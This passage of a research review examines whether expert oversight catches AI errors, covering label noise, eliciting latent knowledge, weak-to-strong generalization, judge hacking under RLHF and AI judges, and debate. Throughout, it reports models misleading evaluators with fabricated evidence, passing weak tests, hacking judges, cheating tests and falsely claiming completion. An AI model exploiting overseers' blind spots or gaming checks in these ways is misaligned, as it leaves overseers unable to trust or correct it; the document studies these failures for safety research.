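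The AI systems seem to have won because they said more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. A confident tone didn't explain the difference. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the people did, though they also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their lead.

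Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims against web searches. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much opinions changed, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants couldn't tell which persuaders were unreliable. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

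This is worrying for any overseer who has to judge a long answer, but it doesn't show that false claims persuade as well as true ones. The team didn't randomly assign anyone to hear false claims. Persuaders who made more claims may have differed in other ways, and with only 13 data points, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of claims from that of the number of accurate ones. Policy proposals also aren't true or false, so a participant who changed their mind had not necessarily made a mistake.

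The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But all the participants were members of the public, and the better informed might just be people who follow the news, so this is weak evidence of how specialists would respond.

In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for politics but not for oversight, because an overseer usually approves or rejects an answer right after reading it.

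### Specialists in their own field

The studies by Liu and Hackenburg tested AI-written arguments on members of the public. The studies that included experts used texts written by people in 2012 or earlier. None of these studies tested whether an AI system could persuade a specialist of something false about the specialist's own subject. Inferring that it could from the results on lay judges requires assuming that specialists respond in the same way. The older studies are evidence against that assumption for irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations, which didn't impress people who knew the relevant field.

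The OpenAI experiment on code review comes closer to a direct test, since the reviewers were judging AI-written code in their own field. But people had inserted the bugs, and nobody tried to persuade the reviewers that the code was sound. The reviewers may have missed bugs because the bugs were subtle, not because the code's style misled them.

An answer could get false claims past experts without impressing them, by making more claims than they have time to check. Suppose an answer makes 37 factual claims, three of them false. An expert would recognise any of the three on checking it, but has time to check only ten claims. If the expert picks ten at random, the chance of missing all three is (27 × 26 × 25)/(37 × 36 × 35), or about 38%. A novice who was equally able to check claims and independently picked ten at random would have the same chance of missing all three, and both would miss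 them only 14% of the time. But people don't choose at random. If the expert and the novice both check the claims that are easiest to look up, and the false ones are hard to look up, both will approve the answer every time. Neither believes anything false about the subject beforehand, so testing their knowledge wouldn't reveal the problem.

Experts who write the answer key before seeing any AI output can't be swayed by its style, just as they can't be anchored by it. This works for multiple-choice questions and problems with a single numerical answer, but not for a mathematical proof, a product plan or an argument that a model is safe to release, since many different versions could be acceptable. For those, the expert has to judge the version the AI system wrote after reading the same prose as the novice, so its style can affect the scoring.

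## Does a model trained on human judgements learn the humans' errors?

Developers also train AI models on human judgements, so human errors affect more than test scores. People label examples, for instance by marking answers as right or wrong, and training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Whether the model learns the labellers' mistakes depends on how those mistakes are spread across the examples.

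Suppose people label 10,000 medical claims as true or false, with 1,000 claims on each of ten topics, and get 10% of the labels wrong. If the mistakes are random slips, about 100 labels on each topic are wrong, and nothing about a claim predicts whether its label is wrong. A model trained on these labels can learn only the pattern in the correct ones, so it could end up right nearly all the time.

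Now suppose the labellers make no random errors but all believe that antibiotics cure viral infections, and one of the ten topics consists of claims whose truth depends on this. They mislabel all 1,000 of those claims. The error rate is still 10%, but the wrong labels are consistent, so the model learns that antibiotics cure viral infections just as it learns everything else. It is right 90% of the time, and more labels from the same people won't improve that.

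If the same people marked the test, the model trained on the misconception would score 100% and the model trained on slips about 90%, so the worse model would rank higher.

Let η(x) be the probability that a labeller gets claim x wrong. The usual training objective pushes the model's probability for the correct label towards 1 − η(x), so with two options the model favours the correct label wherever η(x) is below one half. Slips make η 10% everywhere, while the misconception makes it 0% on nine topics and 100% on the tenth.

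A model can tolerate many random errors in its training labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At the highest level of noise, only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, when chance alone would give about ten, but the best network still recognised 91% of new digits. Networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90%, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

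In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied labelling errors that are spread evenly over the options. They proved that, with K options and enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of noisy labels is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 50% for true-or-false questions and 90% for classifying the ten digits.

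Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one. But the errors in their data depended only on which digit an image showed, not on how it was drawn. If a labeller instead reads every 7 with a crossbar as a 4, then 4 is the most common label among those sevens, however rare they are overall, and a network that can detect the crossbar will learn the error.

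### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

A model could also learn something more general than individual misconceptions, namely how to predict what the labellers would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by choosing plans to operate the vault's machinery. One part, the predictor, works out what a plan will do and what a camera in the vault will then show. The designers want a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label.

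Two different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's conclusions about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

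If every training label is correct, both reporters fit the labels equally well, and it's unclear which one training would produce. If people mislabel some cases because the video is misleading, the human simulator fits better, since it reproduces their mistakes while the direct translator gives correct answers that don't match the labels.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels, but a reporter could still fit them by simulating a more careful or better-informed person. The person operating the vault could try to fool other people and then label the case, since operators know what tricks they used. These labels would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a very thorough viewer who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. The designers could go further and have AI assistants teach people more science before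 they label anything. The reporter could then simulate people who know that science, and it would still give the wrong answer when a plan relies on something that even they don't understand.

So replacing novice labels with expert labels changes where the two kinds of reporter disagree. The table below assumes that the model has worked out the right answer to every question and that experts write the answer key.

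| Question | Direct translator | Simulator of novices | Simulator of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and experts are both right | Right | Right | Right |
| Only experts are right | Right | Wrong, loses a point | Right |
| Novices and experts share an error | Right, loses a point | Wrong, gains a point | Wrong, gains a point |

Expert labels fix the middle row. They do nothing for the bottom one, where the direct translator has the lowest score of the three.

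Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. They are fairly optimistic about errors in the labels. Designers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that it's worse than an alternative, and could train an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled. They could also recheck the few labels with an unusually large influence on the trained model. These are good remedies for slips and for cases that people recognise as hard. They look weaker against a shared misconception, because experts who hold one are confident, and another expert who rechecked the label would confirm it.

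### Which pattern is simpler?

Training tends to favour simple patterns over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, so the argument about models learning their labellers' errors depends on whether the truth or the labellers' judgements are easier to describe.

A model trained on human judgements might learn the truth instead of the humans' errors, because the truth may be simpler to learn. People's answers follow the facts where they understand a subject and depart from them where they don't, so predicting those answers seems to require a model of the facts plus a model of the person's ignorance. A direct translator only needs to find which parts of the predictor correspond to human concepts such as "diamond" and "room".

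But those parts may be hard to find. The complexity of a human simulator depends on people and doesn't grow with the predictor. If a future predictor tracked individual atoms, the rule for turning its calculations into "the diamond is in the room" might be longer than a description of how a person reasons. The model may also have already learned a lot about human reasoning, in which case a simulator can reuse that knowledge with little added complexity.

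Christiano and colleagues looked for a training penalty that would reliably rule out the human simulator, and found a counterexample to each one they tried. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for new ideas on the problem, describes another attempt. Because a simulator uses little of the information in the predictor's internal state, designers could reward reporters whose answers vary with that state. But a reporter could use the state as a random number to pick among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without reflecting what happened.

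Errors in the labels can outweigh a difference in simplicity. Suppose describing a human simulator takes D more bits than describing a direct translator, and each label that the translator gets wrong costs b bits to record as an exception. With N labels, of which a share s are wrong in a way the simulator predicts, the translator is the shorter description of the data only if

N × s × b < D

If D is 50,000 and b is 10, the translator is the shorter description until it needs more than 5,000 exceptions. When 1% of labels contain a predictable error, the simulator becomes shorter after 500,000 labels. If careful experts cut that share to 0.1%, it takes 5 million labels. Random slips don't affect the comparison, because neither reporter predicts them. Real training doesn't strictly minimise description length, and nobody knows D for a real model, but the formula shows why more data could favour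 the simulator if some of the errors are systematic.

A model can learn different patterns for different claims. If a misconception fits in a single sentence, such as that antibiotics cure viral infections, adding it as an exception to an otherwise truthful model takes very little added complexity. In the example with 10,000 claims, one short rule would account for all 1,000 wrong labels. So I expect a model to copy compact, consistent misconceptions long before it becomes a general simulator of the people who hold them.

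### Popular falsehoods

Early language models learned mainly by predicting text from the web, which contains many common mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health and law. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

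The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better than small ones on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception, so they had apparently learned more of what people believe, including the false parts.

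Some of the effect comes from how Lin and colleagues scored answers and chose questions. A vague answer or "no comment" counts as truthful, which helps small models that give uninformative answers. The team also tried many questions on the largest GPT-3 model first and dropped those it reliably got right. That would make this model look worse, but it doesn't explain why larger models also did worse in other model families.

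These scores are out of date. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models trained in other ways, including on human feedback, which scored higher but still well below the human participant. Training on human judgements should discourage falsehoods that the judges recognise, so a current chatbot should be much less likely to present the mirror superstition as fact. A high score today would be hard to interpret, though, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in the models' training data.

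TruthfulQA also contains only falsehoods that its makers recognised, and they supported each answer with a source such as a Wikipedia page. A model that had learned to predict well-informed people's answers would therefore do about as well as one that had learned to report the truth. Improvement on the benchmark shows that models have stopped repeating some errors of the general public, but it is little evidence of whether they repeat errors that well-informed people also make.

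### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a student model can overcome its teacher's errors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those flawed labels. The small model stands in for human overseers and the large one for a future system that knows more than they do.

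They compared the student with a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the small model gets 60% right, the copy gets 90%, and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitates the small model recovers none of it.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
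| Language benchmarks, weakest teacher and largest student, with a confidence term | Nearly 80%, against about 25% without the term |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, above 40% when the teacher was close to the student |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Recognising images | 42% and 58% for two different students |

The confidence term, added to the training objective, rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's label.

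Almost every student beat its teacher, which favours the view that the truth is the easier pattern to learn. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors. Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. A simple classifier, trained on correct labels and given only the model's internal activity, got 72% right before the model was trained on flawed labels and 78% after.

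The students did copy some errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. How much they copied depended on the kind of error. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students on two sets of labels with the same accuracy. Students barely improved on labels from a teacher whose every prediction they could reproduce, but did much better than labels in which some had been flipped at random. When the team added random flips to the reproducible teacher's labels, the student removed the flips but kept the teacher's systematic errors, so its accuracy ended up close to the teacher's.

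They also made the teacher trivial to predict by adding a sentence stating the teacher's opinion to every question. The student then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% in the ordinary set-up. With the confidence term, it recovered about 5%, compared with about 80% without the added sentence.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting people, and Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main reasons their experiment may be too optimistic. Their student models had learned from human text, which taught them little about the peculiar mistakes of a small language model but would have taught them a great deal about human mistakes. This may be why larger models copied fewer of the teacher's errors in this experiment, while larger models in TruthfulQA repeated more popular falsehoods.

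Their other main worry is that the students' training text probably already contained correct answers, written by people, to many of the test questions. The image experiment is a partial check on this. Its students had learned from unlabelled pictures, and they still beat their teacher.

The experiment also can't show that a student model avoids the errors people make, because people supplied the labels that count as correct. In the chatbot task, the "correct" reply is the one that people preferred.

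*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. For a simple case measured in squared error, suppose the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student, trained to match the teacher as closely as it can, still differs from it by 0.04. If the assumptions hold, the student's error is at most 0.06. The gain comes from the teacher's mistakes that the student couldn't reproduce, so a student flexible enough to reproduce them all would match the teacher and have no guaranteed gain.

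The paper also advises against training the student for too long, and results from Burns and colleagues suggest why. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. It seems to have learned the correct pattern early and the teacher's errors later. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

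But finding the best moment to stop training required correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels captured only about a third of that gain. Where experts share an error, nobody has correct labels to check against, and a developer who tracked the model's agreement with experts would see that agreement keep rising as the model learned the error.

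## Would a more capable model seek out the errors that no expert catches?

A model's remaining mistakes can be mostly ones that experts miss, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. When people keep only the answers they approve of, the errors that remain are the ones they can't see. Expert review has this effect on a finished piece of work. Search and training have it more thoroughly, because they choose among many answers by score.

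### What survives a review

Suppose an AI system writes a long research report with 100 errors. Ninety are ordinary errors, such as arithmetic slips, and ten come from misconceptions that the reviewers share. Each review catches 95% of the ordinary errors and 10% of the shared ones, and the system corrects whatever the reviewers catch.

| | Ordinary errors | Shared errors | Percentage that are shared |
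|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After one review | 4.5 | 9 | 67% |
| After two reviews | 0.2 | 8.1 | 97% |

The reviews are worth doing, since they cut the total from 100 errors to about eight. But the reviewers see only the errors they catch, about 87 in the first review and five in the second, so they could easily conclude that the report is nearly clean.

Each review multiplies the ratio of shared to ordinary errors by 0.90/0.05, or 18. This assumes that the second review catches ordinary errors at the same rate as the first, although the survivors are probably harder to spot. If it caught only half of the surviving ordinary errors, 78% of the remaining errors would be shared instead of 97%. The numbers are made up, but the shared fraction rises whenever reviewers catch shared errors less often than ordinary ones.

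A more capable model would probably make fewer ordinary errors. If it made nine instead of 90, but still made ten shared errors that it had learned from human text and labels, 95% of the errors left after a single review would be shared ones.

### What a search finds

Suppose a model writes arguments for a wrong answer, and the judge can't see the flaw in 2% of them. If the model writes 100 independent arguments, the probability that at least one has a flaw the judge can't see is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A developer who keeps the argument that the judge rates highest will then probably keep one with a flaw the judge can't see.

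The independence assumption matters a lot. Blind spots might instead belong to questions, so that every argument gets through on 2% of questions and none gets through on the rest. The probability would then stay at 2% even after 100 attempts. Real cases probably lie between this and full independence.

The calculation also assumes that the judge likes the flawed argument at least as much as any sound one. If the model can easily find the right answer and argue for it well, the search may pick that sound argument instead. So the risk is greatest on questions that the model rarely gets right.

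Reinforcement learning is a search in which the model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this process selects for the score. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train one model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to give answers that the first model scores highly.

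The team used two tasks. In the reading task, taken from QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

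For the reading task, the team trained one version of the model on judgements of that task and another on general chatbot preferences. There weren't enough human judgements of programs, so the programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who had typically written two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

| | Reading, judgements of this task | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
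|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first column, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The trained reading models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it made up. Some of the trained programming model's wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on this model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, correctness improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less.

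The experiment could measure this because its answer keys didn't come from the evaluators. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had answered the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each. If the evaluators' verdicts had been the key, training would have appeared to raise the model's accuracy by 6 to 14 points. The evaluators would also have scored 100%, because their verdicts would have been checked against themselves.

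A second group of evaluators working under the same time limit would have provided a more realistic answer key, but perhaps not a much better one. On the programming task, evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the full set of tests (0.49), so much of their agreement apparently came from shared errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But the figures above may reflect one faulty set-up more than ordinary RLHF, and it would be unwise to rely on their size.

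### Training against a flawed AI judge

More recent experiments use an AI model as the judge, which makes it easy to score many answers. The training process uses only the judge's verdicts, while the researchers check the answers against a hidden answer key.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated.

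The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, because even a judge that approves every answer is wrong only about the incorrect ones. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason at length, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 points. A more capable model therefore has less room to hack its judge on a given task, but developers also use more capable models for harder tasks.

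The wrong answers also fooled judges that played no part in the training. A panel of models from three different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, approved 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. A similar gap between approval and accuracy appeared in code and competition maths without any training, when a program selected the best of many candidate answers. This is the search calculation in practice, although an answer key could reveal these judges' mistakes.

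In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used larger models, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, and harder maths problems. The judge was a weaker model whose own answers were right about two thirds of the time. The model in training peaked at about 73% accuracy, compared with 77% when the team rewarded it for correct answers. After that peak, its accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Debate training reduced this effect, but the team had to limit the length of the critic's messages to stop the critic from hacking the judge.

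The model learned to address the judge in ways unrelated to the mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

In another run, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training soon taught it to solve the problems instead, because correct answers won more approval. It then began to hack the judge. The reward seems to have mattered far more than the instruction, and it pushed the model towards correct answers only while those were the easiest way to win approval.

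### Does the judge's skill or the gap matter more?

How badly a model hacks its judge might depend on how much better or worse the judge is than the model, or only on how good the judge is. Kenton and colleagues found that hacking sped up when they weakened the judge, but this result fits both explanations, because weakening the judge also changes the gap between judge and model.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training two small models against different judges, in twelve pairings. The table shows three judges of increasing size from one family, paired with the smaller model:

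| Judge's size, in parameters | Wrong answers the judge accepted, before → late in training | Correct answers to new problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Across the twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end. The best judge was the hardest to fool, but the model still got it to accept three times as many wrong answers as before training. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families varied widely.

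The speed of hacking is harder to explain. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its model was fooled by wrong answers 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. A second planned comparison pointed the same way, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and the two were about equally good at the problems. These results are therefore little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model, which is the case that matters most for overseeing superhuman AI.

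Training on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so that model could have improved with a better training signal. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even when trained on the correct answers, so the judges can't be the only reason it didn't improve.

### Which errors get found first?

A judge can have many flaws that a particular model never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the best predictor of which flaw a model would exploit first was a product of two rates:

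exposure = how often the model produces the flawed kind of answer × how often the judge accepts it

The team took 14 known kinds of empty or evasive answer that some AI judges accept, and planted them in a small model's training examples at different rates. They trained the model against seven judges. In the twelve main runs where the model hacked its judge, the kind of answer it exploited first was always the one planted at the highest rate. In just six of those runs, it was also the kind the judge accepted most often.

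These answers had to be planted because the model almost never produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 earlier responses fell into any of the 14 kinds, and the runs without planted answers showed no hacking in the time available. The findings come from one small model and flaws that were already known, so they may not apply to subtler errors or longer training.

If errors from common misconceptions do carry over, training will reinforce them long before it reinforces rare errors that would fool every expert. Suppose a misconception appears in 3% of a model's answers because human writing is full of it, and expert judges accept it 95% of the time. Suppose also that an ingenious argument would fool every judge but appears in only one answer in 10,000. Out of that many answers, the judges would accept the misconception 285 times and the argument once.

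The ingenious argument could still take over later. Lyu and colleagues found that a second kind of answer sometimes replaced the first if the judge accepted the second more often and the model kept producing it.

All the hacking in the experiment happened on hard problems. The training method reinforces an answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same problem. The judge approves most answers to easy problems and rejects most answers to hard ones, so an approved wrong answer gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on a hard problem as on an easy one.

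### Errors in AI-written safety research

The stakes are highest if AI systems start doing the research that people would use to decide whether the next AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies the next one. Human researchers review the work, which ends in an estimate of how likely the new system is to be "scheming" (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps study its successor.

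Bowkis and colleagues argue that research done by AI agents could go badly wrong even if none of the agents is scheming. Training on human feedback selects for research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make strange mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. They could rely on arguments that nobody can follow, or produce so much work that reviewers rush.

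Some of the evidence comes from current models, which have produced convincing but false proofs and oversold unfinished work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

Errors can also arise when people combine studies that are each correct. Suppose a research team starts with a 20% estimate that a new system is scheming, and ten studies all come out in its favour. Each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, each favourable result halves the odds of scheming, and ten of them bring the probability down to about 1 in 4,100.

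Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that it is false. If it is false, a scheming system does as well on the tests as a safe one. Allowing for this, the probability of scheming after ten favourable results is about 1 in 80, some fifty times higher. A reviewer who shares the assumption could check every study carefully and not notice that the risk is higher.

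Human research has the same problem, but scientists have corrected many shared errors by testing their predictions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and then a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety research may not get the chance to correct its errors this way, because people might discover that an assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system.

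They suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. This is sandwiching, so it would not detect the experts' own errors. They also suggest having AI systems work on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended. This test is less vulnerable to expert error when an experiment settled the answer.

### How much these experiments show

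The judges in these experiments were weak. Wang's judges, for instance, answered yes or no without any reasoning, and the strongest of them accepted a solution whose only mistake was in adding the last three numbers. A mathematician with a few minutes would have rejected it. Better judges were harder to fool, which suggests that careful human experts would do better than any judge in these studies.

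That holds for ordinary errors, but experts who share a misconception would still approve the answers that depend on it.

Every error in these experiments was also visible to someone, or there would have been no sound answer key to reveal it. Some of the judges could even have caught the errors themselves. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of a set of wrong answers when it simply checked them, but only 1.2% when it first had to commit to an answer of its own. It was able to reject nearly all of them, but the answers it was shown swayed its judgement. None of these studies shows a model exploiting an error that every expert makes.

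They do show how selection works when the judge is wrong. Training responds only to the judge's verdict, so it reinforces an approved error in the same way whether a better-informed person could catch it or nobody could.

Whether a model less knowledgeable than experts could discover an error they all miss depends on where the error comes from. A model can pick up a misconception from human text without being very capable, and review will then preserve it. Finding a new blind spot is much harder. If one argument in a million hits one, a training run of 76,800 answers, the length of Lyu and colleagues' runs, has about a 7% chance of producing even one, and a single approved answer would not teach the model much.

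A model that knows more than its judges could work out which steps they cannot check, so it might not have to rely on chance to get errors past them. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and model had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a superhuman system could cause different kinds of failure. They add that their set-up may be realistic if each generation of AI ends up judging the next.

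## Can debate, AI assistance or juries correct errors that the judges share?

A judge who approves a flawed answer may reject it once somebody points out the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to point out such flaws. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

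Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both AI systems do best by telling the truth, and a person could supervise systems that know far more than any human. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

In one of their examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number. If Bob thinks she is wrong, he asks her for the count in each half of the range and challenges the half where she is lying. They keep halving the range this way until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and check whether that one number is prime.

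Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. To defend her total, she has to count a number that isn't prime, and she chooses 91 because many people think it is. A judge who thinks so will declare her the winner. But Bob can reply that 7 × 13 = 91, and a judge who can multiply will change the verdict, even if every other judge made the same mistake about 91. So debate can correct an error that everybody shares if a debater knows about it and can refute it using steps that the judge gets right. If the judge also got the multiplication wrong, Bob would have no way to correct the error.

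Irving and colleagues prove that perfectly played debate can settle a very large class of mathematical problems, including perfect play in many board games. The judge in the proof is a simple algorithm that is, by definition, right about the last step of the debate. They present the result as an analogy for debate with human judges, since a human can be wrong about that step.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, as a player might exploit one in a computer game, and leaves biased judges to future research. Researchers who favour debate accept that the problem is serious. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as one of the conditions for debate to work, and another UK AISI page calls systematic human error a major problem for the correctness of debate.

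A good refutation can fail because the judge doesn't follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which an AI judge had picked the wrong side. Eleven of the verdicts came from the judge's mistakes in logic, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that the dishonest side had played to a human judge's false intuition in 29% of mistaken verdicts after debates and 24% of those after consultancies. Because these are shares of the mistakes, they don't show which method led to more mistakes, but they do show that an opponent doesn't always talk a judge out of a false intuition.

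### Judges who start with a wrong belief

Two experiments measured what people believed before and after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the two statements.

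Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims about the disease that experts had checked against journal articles. The AI advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o, could cite reference documents, and the judges could ask them questions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after:

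| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped in every row, and consultancy helped only the sceptics. But in the first row the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and it finished about nine points ahead. The percentages imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, small enough that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Rahman and colleagues' comparison is stronger because it rests on 448 sessions of each kind and the two groups started within two points of each other.

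The sceptics and the mainstream group were about equally accurate before the debates, so a person's general view of COVID-19 had little effect on how accurately they judged specific claims. Confidence in a wrong answer mattered more. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence. This is discouraging for shared errors, since people are often sure of things they learned in training and that all their colleagues believe.

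A single adviser moved judges towards the truth or away from it, depending on which side it had to argue. When judges started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% ended up right. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% were still right at the end. When the adviser supported a judge's wrong answer, 81% stuck with it. This last case is the closest of the three to an AI system that shares its overseer's misconception.

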